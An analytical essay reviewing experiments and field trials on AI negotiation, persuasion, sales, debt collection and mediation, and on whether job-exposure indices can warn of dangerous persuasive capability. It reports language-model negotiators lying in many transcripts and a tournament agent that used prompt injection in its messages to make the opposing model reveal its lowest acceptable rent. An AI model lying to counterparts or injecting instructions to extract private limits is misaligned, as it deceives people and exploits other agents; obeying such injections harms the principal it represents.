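In 2017 Mike Lewis and co-authors trained neural networks to divide a set of items with a partner by exchanging ordinary sentences. In 2022 a team at Meta built Cicero, which reached human-level play in Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and break alliances in private talks. Cicero joined a language model to a planning module that proposed moves. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues treat Cicero as evidence that a machine can combine language with strategy when a game has enough structure. Diplomacy has a lot of structure, since every player can see the board and knows the legal moves.

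AI agents also learned to bargain without language. Bergemann and colleagues describe how Green and Plunkett trained neural networks in 2022 on past sales from eBay's "Best Offer" system, where buyers and sellers exchange price offers. The agents did better than human buyers because they made more aggressive opening offers and bargained for longer.

With general-purpose language models, researchers no longer had to build a new system for each game. But early models accepted deals that were worse than their fallback and kept negotiating when no deal could benefit both sides. Bergemann and colleagues attribute these faults to training that rewards models for being fluent and agreeable.

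### GPT-5 against business students

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison between AI and trained human bargainers. They adapted scenarios from MBA negotiation courses and had students at an American business school bargain with OpenAI's GPT-5 at the end of their course. The two sides exchanged written messages for up to six rounds, and neither knew the other's fallback. In some sessions, GPT-5 had an add-on that made it track the other side's preferences and plan each round.

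| | Property sale | Job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Issues | Price only | Salary, bonus, start date, location and others |
| Sessions in the main analysis | 68 | 40 |
| GPT-5's role | Always the buyer | Recruiter or candidate, at random |
| GPT-5's average pie share | 60.3% | 46.2% |
| Students' average pie share | 39.7% | 53.8% |

In the property sale, GPT-5 took significantly more than the students, with or without the add-on. This is good evidence that it can negotiate a price competently, but weaker evidence that it bargains better than people do. The students were always the sellers, and none played the buyer, so the experiment doesn't show what share a human buyer would have won.

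Another of the PieArena scenarios shows how much a role can matter. In it, a homeowner haggles with a contractor over the price of a job, and 13 language models took turns in both roles. Zhu and colleagues estimated the advantage of one role over the other, separately from the models' skill, at 0.477 on the logistic scale. For two equally skilled bargainers, that gives the favoured role a share of

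1 / (1 + e^(−0.477)) = 0.62

or slightly more than GPT-5 took from the students. The property sale may not favour buyers in this way, but the experiment cannot rule it out.

The job offer negotiation is a fairer test because roles were assigned at random. The students did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They had just been coached on this kind of negotiation, while GPT-5 had its add-on in every session. The students also did the exercise at home as a final assignment, so some may have had help. Forty sessions are too few to establish that the two sides were equal, but the results make it unlikely that GPT-5 was very bad at bargaining over several issues at once.

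Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which trained students negotiated about as well as professionals. If that holds here, these results are also evidence about working negotiators, at least in short text exchanges.

### Large differences between models

The only sessions between two humans used a different job-offer scenario, and measured how much value a pair created rather than who got it. The 23 pairs of students reached 87.4 percent of the largest possible pie on average. Zhu and colleagues then had copies of the same model negotiate with each other:

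| Pair | Without the add-on | With the add-on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

Without the add-on, three of the 13 models created significantly more value than the students and six created significantly less. With it, none did significantly worse. However, the averages cover only verified deals, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the add-on reached a verified deal in only 12 of 20 attempts. Two copies of one model may also cooperate more easily than two strangers.

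When different models faced each other, GPT-5 took an average of 58.2 percent of the pie and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 took 40.3 percent. Rankings changed with the type of negotiation. Of the 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest estimated skill in negotiations over several issues, although its lead over the next few was within the margin of error. It came eleventh in haggling over a single price. A claim that "AI can negotiate" should therefore specify the model, the support it had, and what it was negotiating over. All 13 models had passed an entry test that required them to walk away every time from a sale where no deal was possible, so the results are not typical of chatbots in general.

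### Lying and the size of the share

Zhu and colleagues used language models to look for lies in the transcripts, without telling them which system had written what, and checked the models' judgements against human ones. Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of 39.9 percent, GPT-5 22.6 percent and Grok 4 11.3 percent. Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate, for example, rose from 23.3 percent in negotiations over several issues to 50.4 percent in those over price alone, probably because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check.

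Across 3,270 multi-issue deals, the side that lied more tended to get a slightly larger share. A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference between the two sides' lie rates was associated with a share about 1.9 percentage points larger. The side with the better reputation, as rated from the transcript, tended to get a smaller share, by a similar amount.

These are correlations, and models that bargain harder may also lie more. A model also didn't have to lie often to do well. Grok 4.1 Fast took 55.3 percent of the pie on average with a lie rate of 18.2 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro took 54.7 percent and lied more than twice as often. But the experiment gave the models no reason to protect their reputations, because opponents couldn't refuse to deal with a known liar later.

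### Warm words and hard numbers

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) compared prompts for AI negotiators. They invited 253 people to write the prompts, ran them all on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and had each resulting agent negotiate with every other. The agents negotiated the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The first version of the paper reports about 120,000 negotiations, and the version published in 2026 reports more than 180,000.

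Agents with warm, empathetic prompts reached deals more often, and in the rental and job negotiations they earned more points overall. When talks ended in a deal, though, warm agents got less and dominant ones got more, so warmth helped mainly by preventing breakdowns. The agents also negotiated with 259 people, whose ratings of the experience correlated with those from AI counterparts (0.54), so people may respond to warmth in a similar way.

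Some of the most successful tactics would not work on people. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that one of the best agents at claiming value used prompt injection, putting instructions in its messages to make the other model reveal private information. In the rent example, the tenant would tell the landlord's agent to state the lowest rent it could accept, and the agent would obey. A high score against other models can therefore reflect their weaknesses as much as the winner's skill.

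The finding on warmth seems to conflict with *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (Jeon, Suh and colleagues, 2025). In 1,737 rounds of price bargaining between models from 2024, sellers with a competitive persona won 65 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for those with a cooperative persona. A seller won if the price was above the midpoint between the buyer's and seller's limits. Only 5.5 percent of rounds were draws, and the average price in those draws was exactly the midpoint, which suggests that few, if any, of the counted rounds ended without a deal. An agent gains nothing from being good at keeping talks going when they hardly ever break down.

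Bergemann and colleagues studied 15,000 negotiations between five leading models and also found that aggression helped. The most successful model opened far from its limit and then made measured concessions, and it had both the largest share of the gains and the highest deal rate. The most accommodating model, which conceded quickly, had the lowest of both as a buyer. This is compatible with the tournament if warmth refers to tone and aggression to the prices proposed, since a negotiator can ask for an aggressive price in a friendly message.

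### What training changes

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that when they told a model what its counterpart valued, it used the information accurately in its reasoning but did not reliably get a better deal. For example, a model acting for a landlord might recognize that the tenant wanted a short lease and agree to one without asking for a higher rent in return. The final terms depended heavily on the opening offers.

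There is similar evidence that models are too rigid. *LLM Rationalis?* compares four models with human negotiators and finds that people adjust their opening offers and the pace of their concessions to the balance of power much more than the models do.

These weaknesses do not necessarily conflict with GPT-5's results, because the models in PieArena differed widely and a bargainer can do well out of a strong opening offer without much strategy. Researchers have also shown that the weaknesses stem partly from training and support. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada et al., 2026) reports that feedback on how good each deal was for the model substantially improved results, both through prompts and through further training.

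Bergemann and colleagues trained two small open models from the Qwen3 family in two stages. They first had the models imitate synthetic negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but made them reach fewer deals. They then used reinforcement learning against a fixed, stronger opponent, which brought the deal rate back up but lost some of the extra share.

The researchers trace the trade-off to the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a losing deal. A tenant's agent got no credit for turning down a flat at £1,050 when it could get one elsewhere for £1,000. With a better reward, training might not sacrifice one goal for the other. For now, an untrained model's test score is best read as a minimum for what someone could get out of it.

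### How people treat an AI across the table

An AI that bargains well can still do badly if people treat it differently from a human. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had laboratory participants divide 100 points with either another person or a GPT-based agent. Player 1 made the first offer. If player 2 refused it, player 2 made a counteroffer, and if player 1 refused that, player 1 made a final offer. Each further stage multiplied player 1's points by 0.6 and player 2's by 0.4.

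Two players who cared only about points would settle at once, on terms that can be found by working backwards from the last stage, where player 1 could demand nearly all 100 points. Waiting costs player 1 40 percent, so an offer of 60 in the middle stage would be just as good and would leave player 2 with 40. Waiting costs player 2 60 percent, so those 40 points are worth 40 × 0.4 = 16 to player 2 at the start. Player 1 should therefore offer 16 and keep 84.

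Fu and colleagues found that people offered more to human opponents than to the AI. When the AI's earnings could benefit another participant, people became more willing to accept its unfair offers, but they did not offer it significantly more. The experiment tests people's attitudes toward an AI opponent more than the AI's skill, because the players exchanged only numbers.

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, isolated the effect of the AI label from that of skill. Groups of three divided 12 points, and any two players could agree on a split and leave out the third. The screen labeled some players as AI, but all 2,234 participants were human. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18 percent less per round. They were in fewer of the final agreements (83.5 percent against 88.2 percent), but most of the earnings gap came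 from getting worse terms when they were included. The penalty was about the same when the instructions described the AI as acting on behalf of a person.

An AI that bargains as well as a human agent could therefore bring its client less money. A client might reasonably keep the human agent for that reason, even though the AI is equally capable.

The penalty may not apply in every negotiation. Fu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and Huang in which human retailers negotiated wholesale prices and quantities with AI suppliers. The results mostly resembled those of negotiations between people. The AI suppliers got higher prices only when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange offers but not messages.

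### Writing statements of common ground

The best evidence on mediation comes from Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built an AI mediator for groups discussing social and political issues. Each member writes an opinion, and the mediator drafts statements that the whole group might support. Members then criticise a draft, and the mediator revises it.

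The 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was modest, holding in 56 percent of cases according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Groups were less divided after AI mediation, but not after simply sharing opinions. The results were similar in a citizens' assembly whose members reflected the country's demographics.

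This is much closer to O*NET's definition of negotiation than any of the bargaining experiments, because the AI has no side and tries to reconcile other people's views. But it tests only part of a mediator's job. A divorcing couple, for example, may agree on a statement about fairness and still fight over the house. The participants here were discussing policy, so nobody had to give up money or sign anything.

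The AI's statements presented the majority position better than the human ones did, which may also explain part of the AI's advantage. The AI and human statements did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority, and that could be a serious shortcoming in a dispute where the minority can walk out.

Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay written after the experiment, notes that relatively little empirical work has tested how well language models do such tasks. The case for AI mediation is promising but limited, and none of these experiments asked an AI to settle a dispute in which both parties had money at stake, the kind many professional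 mediators handle.

### From the wholesaler to the ambassador

The bargaining results apply more closely to some of O*NET's examples of negotiation than to others. Contracting with a wholesaler to sell goods at a given cost is much like the sale in PieArena, with two sides, a price and a clear limit for each side. Language models can do this kind of bargaining competently in text. Negotiating a treaty as an ambassador differs from the experiments in at least four ways.

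A treaty may have many parties, who can form alliances and exclude each other. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had groups of three trade coloured chips that each player valued differently. In the version with three colours, groups of language models achieved 62 percent of the maximum possible gain and groups of people achieved 59 percent. The models made generous offers that the other players usually accepted, while people's offers were refused more often.

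But people never played against models, so it is unclear whether they would exploit a generous one. A purpose-built program that estimated the other players' valuations from their decisions did better than both people and models, scoring 74 to 80 percent across the three versions of the game. Conventional software may be the better tool for bargaining this structured, though the program, too, played only against copies of itself.

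An ambassador also has *ambiguous goals*. In PieArena, each side had a formula for scoring any contract, but a government may not know how much fishing access it would trade for a lower tariff until its negotiator asks the right questions. Even a landlord who says "find me a good tenant" leaves the letting agent to work out how much rent to give up for a reliable one. A model that excels at maximizing a given score may still be poor at finding out what the score should be.

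The effect of *reputation over years* is also largely untested, because most of the human sessions were short encounters between strangers. Even in Godazgar's experiment, groups stayed together for only ten rounds. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, cite evidence that people who feel good about one negotiation tend to get better economic results in the next. They list the effects of warmth and dominance over repeated encounters as an open question. The small gain associated with lying in PieArena could become a loss if the same two sides met every year.

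Finally, an ambassador needs *authority to commit* a government, and the government has to trust the ambassador with it. In the experiments, a model could accept a bad deal without harming anyone. Most PieArena models never accepted terms worse than their fallback, but ERNIE 4.5 stayed within its limit only 95 percent of the time. One bad contract in twenty could wipe out the gains from the other nineteen. The prompt injection in the tournament points to another risk, because an agent that reveals its limit when asked is unsafe to use in a negotiation, even if it bargains well.

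## Sales, debt collection and bargaining outside the laboratory

Field studies have real stakes, whereas in most laboratory experiments nobody loses money, a job or a customer. The people contacted in the field can hang up, and some hear from the same company for months. Field studies also reflect firms' decisions about where to use a machine and when a person should take over.

Those choices make the results harder to interpret. If a lender gives its chatbot only the smallest debts, the chatbot's collection rate depends on the debts as well as on its skill. Random assignment solves that problem, but the trial still compares two whole services, and one may call more often, answer faster or open by announcing that it is a machine.

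Field evidence can also help show whether the indices were right about jobs even where they were wrong about skills, which laboratory studies cannot do. If customers refuse to deal with machines, human persuaders could keep their jobs however well the machines argue.

### Selling by telephone and by chat

The best-known sales experiment used a chatbot from before the era of large language models. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. The customers came from a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, and the highly structured calls offered them a loan renewal. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a chatbot, it was as effective at selling as proficient workers and four times as effective as inexperienced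 ones.

When the chatbot said before the conversation that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by more than 79.7 percent. If 20 in 100 customers would have bought without the disclosure, about 4 would have bought with it. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The drop in purchases was smaller when the disclosure came later and when customers had used AI before.

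By 2019, a machine could do one narrow kind of selling as well as good human staff. This fits the 2013 ranking, in which Frey and Osborne put telemarketers at the very top. But an employer who had to disclose the machine would have had good reason to keep the staff.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) found no such disadvantage for a sales agent that introduced itself as an AI, but Tannenbaum's own firm sells the agent and ran the trial. The firm made the agent, Javo, from an open model and 4.6 million commercial conversations. On the 20 websites in the trial that already had staff answering customers by live chat, the trial randomly offered visitors either the staff or Javo.

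| | Javo | Human staff |
|---|---|---|
| Chatting visitors who bought, booked or became a sales lead | 11.26% | 11.20% |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| Cost per conversation | $0.06 | $3.40 |

Given the margin of error, Javo's sales could have been anywhere from 5 percent worse than the staff's to 6 percent better. However, the visitors who chatted with Javo may have differed from those who chatted with staff, since across the whole trial about 8 percent of visitors offered Javo wrote to it, compared with 5.8 percent of those offered human chat.

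The results also call for caution because Tannenbaum did not register the study and had no independent statistical review. Under the plan, Javo would match the staff if its sales rate was at most 10 percent lower, but the results use a limit of 7 percent. Javo passes either test, but the limit should not have changed.

Some of the other results are hard to reconcile. Tannenbaum also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in the same chat window on all 100 sites in the trial. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0 percent compared with no chatbot and by 16.9 percent compared with GPT-5.2. These figures imply that GPT-5.2 brought in about 6 percent less revenue per visitor than having no chatbot (1.100 / 1.169 = 0.94), although the margins of error are wide enough that there may have been no loss.

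The 16.9 percent rise in revenue across all visitors is surprising, because only about 8 percent of them wrote to either chatbot. Among those who did, Javo's sales rate was 21.6 percent higher than GPT-5.2's. To produce the overall rise, this small group would have to bring in nearly four fifths of the revenue (16.9 / 21.6 = 0.78) or spend much more per order with Javo. Independent researchers should repeat the trial before anyone relies on its exact figures.

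Tannenbaum also describes an experiment by Fang and co-authors on a large cross-border retail platform. A generative AI chatbot that answered questions before purchase raised sales by 16.3 percent without worsening return rates or customer ratings. The chatbot was compared with no service at all, so the result does not show whether a person would have sold more.

### Asking borrowers to pay

The best field evidence that people still have an advantage comes from debt collection. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese online lender that used both people and machines to phone borrowers who had missed a payment. The machines spoke in an obviously synthetic voice, sorted each reply into one of seven categories, such as a request for more time, and answered from a script.

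Choi and colleagues measured repayments as a share of the amount initially overdue, discounting later payments at 24 percent a year. A gap of 9 points means the machine collected about 9 yuan less for every 100 yuan overdue.

The lender's rules made a fair comparison possible. Debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of principal left stayed with the machine, while people took over larger ones by the sixth day. A borrower who owes 299 yuan is much like one who owes 301, so a jump in repayment at the 300-yuan line is probably due to the caller. Repayment was 9 points lower with the machine after a month and still about 5 points lower after a year. In the long run, the gap was largest for borrowers with low credit scores, who probably needed persuading more than reminding.

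For larger debts, the lender ran a randomised experiment in which people called half of the borrowers from the start, and the machine called the other half until people took over on the fifth day. By then the machine was 12 points behind. The gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, but barely narrowed over the next eleven months. Borrowers the machine had called first were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next twelve payments.

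A first call from an inexperienced employee did no such lasting damage, and repayments caught up within a few days.

To see what went wrong, Choi and colleagues compared the first calls that borrowers answered. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the machine within ten seconds, but their conversations with it were 31 seconds shorter on average. The share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine and less ashamed of breaking it.

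If that explanation is right, better conversation alone would not close the gap. But the cases date from 2021 and 2022, and the scripted system, with seven kinds of reply, was much less capable than a modern voice agent. Upgrades during 2021 that mainly improved its understanding of speech raised early repayments by about 3 points, so at least part of the shortfall was technical.

A language model would converse better than the Chinese lender's script, but it might concede too much. In the simulated cases of *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025), models tended to concede more than human negotiators did. The lender's script was too rigid, because it never let a borrower pay later than the end of the day.

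Companies also use AI to bargain with each other, but the evidence there is much weaker. Walmart's automated negotiations with some suppliers, which Frey and Osborne cited in 2023, show that a large firm trusts a machine with some of its contracts, but not whether human buyers would have got better terms from the same suppliers. To find out, the firm would have to assign suppliers at random to human or machine negotiators, as the Chinese lender did with its borrowers. Without random assignment, savings claimed by the buyer or its software vendor could reflect which contracts the machine received, or the fact that nobody had asked those suppliers for a discount before.

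### Interviewing job applicants

Job interviewers need a different social skill, drawing information out of people rather than changing their minds. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. One group of applicants spoke to a human recruiter, another spoke to an AI voice agent that identified itself as AI at the start, and a third could choose between them. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. The main comparison covered 53,660 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring.

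Job offers went to 9.73 percent of the applicants interviewed by the AI, compared with 8.70 percent of those interviewed by people, a relative increase of 12 percent. The firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

The additional hires seem to have been sound, although recruiters gave higher interview scores to applicants the AI had interviewed and might have been more generous after hearing someone else's interview. The share of all applicants who started work and stayed for at least a month rose by 17 percent, and the 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* reports no decline in the productivity of those hired.

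Among applicants given a choice, 78 percent picked the AI. They may have valued convenience more than its manner, which applicants rated as less natural than a person's. Of those assigned to the AI, 5 percent ended the interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and another 7 percent had technical problems. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters also took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews. This extra review time offset some of the labour the firm saved on interviewing.

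Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the partner firm after the study ended. But unlike Tannenbaum's trial, the study was registered in advance, and the firm had no role in the analysis.

### When people know it is a machine

Frey and Osborne argued in 2023 that personal trust would protect social work from automation even if machines became good at it. The field trials support part of that claim, but people's reactions varied a lot with what the machine wanted from them:

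| Study | Request | Did people know? | Result for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Renew a loan | No | Level with proficient staff |
| Luo and colleagues | Renew a loan | Yes | Purchases at least 79.7% lower than when undisclosed |
| Choi and colleagues | Repay a debt | Yes, from its voice | 9 points behind people after a month |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Answer questions for a job | Yes | 12% more offers than with human interviewers |
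| Tannenbaum | Buy, after asking for help | Yes | Level with ordinary chat staff |

The AI did badly when it phoned people who had not asked for a call, and well when people had come to it for something they wanted. Job applicants have a strong reason to be patient with an AI interviewer, whereas borrowers avoiding a debt have a strong reason not to be.

The difference in results could also be due to when the trials were run. Both bad results came from scripted systems, while both good ones came from later trials of language models. Many more people had used AI by then, and such experience had already reduced the penalty in 2019. None of the trials varied both the technology and the kind of request, so they cannot separate the two explanations. A trial in which a modern voice agent made unsolicited sales calls and disclosed that it was an AI would help to separate them.

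The debt study fits poorly with Frey and Osborne's rule that machines take over transactional relationships most easily. Collection calls are highly transactional, and the lender normally gave an unpaid debt to a different caller each day, so borrowers had no relationship with any of them. Human callers still did better, seemingly because a borrower can feel obliged to a person, even a stranger.

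The law also increasingly requires disclosure. Tannenbaum cites California's rules on bots and the European Union's AI Act, whose duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI applied from August 2026. The results for disclosed machines are therefore the relevant ones for forecasting jobs, but the undisclosed chatbot of 2019 is better evidence of what machines can do, because disclosure changed how customers responded without changing the chatbot's abilities.

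All of these trials took place by telephone or online, so they provide no evidence either way about automating in-person persuasion, such as a letting agent winning over tenants during viewings.

### Why so few people negotiated with Claude

Counts of how people use chatbots may not show whether machines have social skills. Handa and colleagues had Claude record every O*NET skill that its own replies displayed in 500,000 conversations from one week in January 2025, and negotiation hardly appeared.

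The count is probably low partly because the sample covered only people who used Anthropic's own chatbot on free or individual paid plans. It left out business customers and everyone who reached Claude through other software, which is how a company would normally run a sales or collections agent. In Tannenbaum's trial alone, more than 900,000 website visitors chatted with an AI sales agent in five months. Even if those conversations had run on Claude, a sample like this one would have excluded them.

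Some negotiation may also be missing from the labels. If a tenant asks Claude to draft an email requesting a lower rent, the reply shows writing skill, but whether it also shows negotiation skill is a matter of judgement. Handa and colleagues checked samples of their other labels by hand, including those matching conversations to tasks, but they don't report checking the skill labels this way.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the main models behind Anthropic's chatbot that winter, out-persuaded paid humans in the 2025 quiz experiment. The usage counts could not have shown this, because people use a chatbot for what they already believe it can do and for tasks that are easy to hand over by typing. A forecaster who waited for negotiation to appear in the data would probably have noticed the ability late.

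### Job growth and unemployment

Jobs that the indices rated as safe grew faster, at least until language models arrived. Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez compared 21 countries in the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* (2021). Over about a decade, employment grew by 18 percent in low-risk occupations and by 6 percent in high-risk ones. Total employment rose in every country, and according to the OECD's policy brief, it rose more in countries where the risk of automation was higher in 2012.

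Georgieff and Milanez used the OECD's own task-based measure of risk, as Marrison notes in a summary of their work, so their work does not directly test Frey and Osborne's probabilities. But Hyee, writing for the OECD, explains that this measure, like Frey and Osborne's probabilities, is based on the assumption that social intelligence, including the negotiation of complex relationships, is difficult or impossible to automate.

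The assumption therefore worked reasonably well as a guide to employment. That could be because machines were bad at social tasks in the 2010s, or because demand for health care, teaching and management was growing anyway. The direct tests of the 2013 probabilities, by Handel and by Coelli and Borland, were less favourable because official projections and older job categories predicted growth at least as well.

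Growth can also hide disruption, because a firm may dismiss one group of workers and hire a larger group with different skills. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, looked at unemployment directly, using monthly records of benefit claims from every US state between 2010 and 2020. For each occupational group, state and month they calculated

unemployment risk = people claiming benefits / (people claiming benefits + people employed)

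If a state has 1,900 employed sales workers and 100 former sales workers on benefits, the risk is 100 / 2,000, or 5 percent.

They then tested a wide range of scores, including those of Frey and Osborne, Webb, Felten and Eloundou. Individually, the scores predicted unemployment risk poorly. The scores also disagreed with each other, and on average one explained only 11 percent of the variation in another. A model that combined them did much better, explaining 18 percent of the variation in unemployment risk beyond what education, skills, season and region explained.

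Frank and colleagues conclude that each index captures a different part of AI exposure. This is plausible, but their data end in 2020, before language models were in wide use, so any link between unemployment and a score for language-model exposure must come from something else about those jobs. The study also provides little evidence about persuasion in particular, because its occupational groups are so broad that sales engineers and telemarketers, who were at opposite ends of the 2013 ranking, fall into the same one.

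In 2023 Frey and Osborne expected the jobs of call centre operators to disappear. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reported that the number of call centre workers worldwide was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The number had fallen year on year in each of the latest eight quarters, but in none of the 62 before that, going back to 2009. The most recent fall was the steepest.

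In middle-income countries, call centre employment moved in step with other office and administrative jobs until ChatGPT appeared. It then stalled or fell while other white-collar work kept growing. This is suggestive evidence that AI is responsible, but it doesn't come from an experiment that gave chatbots to some call centres and not others.

In the Philippines, by contrast, the outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still expanding, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). These figures cover more than call centres, which may explain part of the difference. Work may also be moving between countries. Revelio Labs found that the decline began in rich countries, and the economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that AI makes it easier to trade labour across borders by reducing the language barrier.

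A drop of 5.3 percent in under three years is far from disappearance, but it matches the direction the 2013 ranking implied for routine telephone work. It is much weaker evidence about the social barrier, because most call centre workers answer questions and solve problems, and a firm can replace many of them with a chatbot that doesn't need to persuade anyone.

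## Whether an exposure index can warn of a dangerous capability

By the time call centre employment falls, the technology responsible is already in use. People worried about fraud or election interference need to know earlier. A useful warning identifies the specific capability, so that they know what to test and guard against, and comes early enough for them to act before the harm occurs. It also has to be reliable, because people ignore warnings that are often false.

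The published exposure indices do badly on all three counts for persuasion, partly because of design choices their builders could change and partly because of limits inherent in any exposure index.

### Lawful jobs and saved hours

An exposure index built from O*NET can score only the tasks O*NET lists, and O*NET describes lawful occupations. It includes telemarketers, fundraisers and public relations specialists, but not romance fraudsters or people who run fake accounts for a foreign government. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Exposure Scores* that O*NET doesn't even have a separate category for data workers, whose work is legal, widespread and necessary for AI systems.

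A high score for a lawful job is an unreliable warning about a similar unlawful one. Insurance agents do some of what a fraudster does when he talks a pensioner out of her savings, but they also fill in a lot of forms, and the score for the whole job doesn't show whether a machine has become better at the forms or at the talking.

The time standard causes a bigger problem. The 2023 rubric asks about a worker's time and the quality of the result, but the damage from a fraud depends on other things:

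expected loss = conversations × success rate × loss per victim

The figures below are invented:

| | Human fraudster | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a day | 20 | 10,000 |
| Success rate | 2% | 1% |
| Loss per victim | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Expected loss a day | £400 | £100,000 |

The chatbot is half as persuasive as the human, so a rater who compared them conversation by conversation would say it makes the result worse and mark the task unexposed. But the chatbot can talk to so many people at once that it does 250 times as much damage. A machine can therefore become dangerous at persuasion well before it is good enough to help a competent salesperson.

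The standard also produces false alarms. A model that halves the time needed to book restaurant tables raises the score of every job that involves bookings, even though it endangers nobody.

### One leap among twenty tasks

Suppose that a job has 20 tasks of equal weight and a model can do 8 of them, for a score of 8/20, or 0.40. The model then becomes extremely good at a ninth task, persuading strangers. The score rises to 9/20, or 0.45. In general,

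change in score = task's share of the job × change in its mark

which here is 0.05 × 1. The score would have risen by exactly as much if the ninth task had been filing expense claims. Across the economy the signal is fainter still. If three jobs in ten include one such task, the average over all jobs goes up by 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015.

A rise of only 0.015 would be hard to distinguish from differences between rating models, since average exposure ranged from 14 to 51 percent depending on which model Yin and colleagues used as the rater. An alarm sensitive enough to catch that rise would go off almost every time somebody switched to a new rating model.

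Averaging hides less when social skills make up much of a job, as they do for the letting agent. Someone watching for persuasion could track the scores for telemarketers and fundraisers instead of the national average. But they would first have to choose persuasion as the skill to watch, without the help the index was supposed to provide.

### A snapshot of what raters believed

Lund and her co-authors at Cohere Labs, the research arm of an AI company, traced how later research used the 2023 exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. Danish researchers used the scores to choose which occupations to follow in a study of chatbot adoption. Others used them as the main measure of exposure in a study of hundreds of millions of job advertisements from 39 countries. Policy analysts now use them to ask which workers need protection and which regions are at risk. Lund and colleagues argue that Eloundou's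 team did not design the scores to answer such questions, and that later work does not always repeat the limits the team stated.

It is easy to confuse saving a worker's time with performing the task, and their own summary does so. They write that the scores were designed to show whether GPT-4 can perform economically valuable tasks, but the rubric was about saving a worker's time.

Lund and colleagues write about labour policy, but their argument applies even more strongly to dangerous capabilities, because a score that is a poor guide to one question about jobs will probably be a worse guide to a question about crime or propaganda.

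They also object that the scores are "signals, not forecasts". To show how old the snapshot is, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. GPT-4 scored 126, and they put the best models of 2026 about 26 percent higher. The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero, but the gap is large.

An exposure index can show how fast AI is improving only if it is measured at least twice and nothing but the technology changes in between. But O*NET has dropped, added and re-rated tasks in twelve quarterly updates since 2023, and researchers have replaced the raters with newer models. A higher score could come from more capable AI, a different task list or a rater that gives higher scores.

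For warning purposes, the worst fault of an exposure index is that it counts raters' beliefs about a skill as data about the skill. A reader who saw Frey and Osborne's 0.035 for lawyers might have taken it as independent evidence that machines would struggle to persuade a jury, though the figure largely reflected the experts' opinion.

An index of this kind can provide a warning about a skill only after its raters have changed their minds. If a model becomes persuasive, the raters must hear about an experiment that shows it before the score can rise in the next edition of the index. The experiment's results are available before then, so they provide an earlier warning.

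Using language models as raters doesn't solve this, since their ratings reflect beliefs learned from people. Lund and colleagues also note that Yin's models differed most in their ratings of supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental and physical work. They argue that trust, judgement and personal relationships matter a great deal in these jobs. If they are right, the ratings are least stable for the jobs that depend most on social skills.

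### What the indices do well

A persuasion experiment tests one skill and can be very expensive. Hackenburg and colleagues needed nearly 77,000 people for theirs. An exposure index uses free data on some 19,000 tasks, and a language model can quickly apply a rubric to all of them. If the next dangerous skill is one nobody has thought to test, a broad survey of what people do at work is more likely to find it than another study of persuasion. O*NET's data are also public, so outsiders can check the ratings and repeat the calculation, which they usually can't do with an AI company's internal tests.

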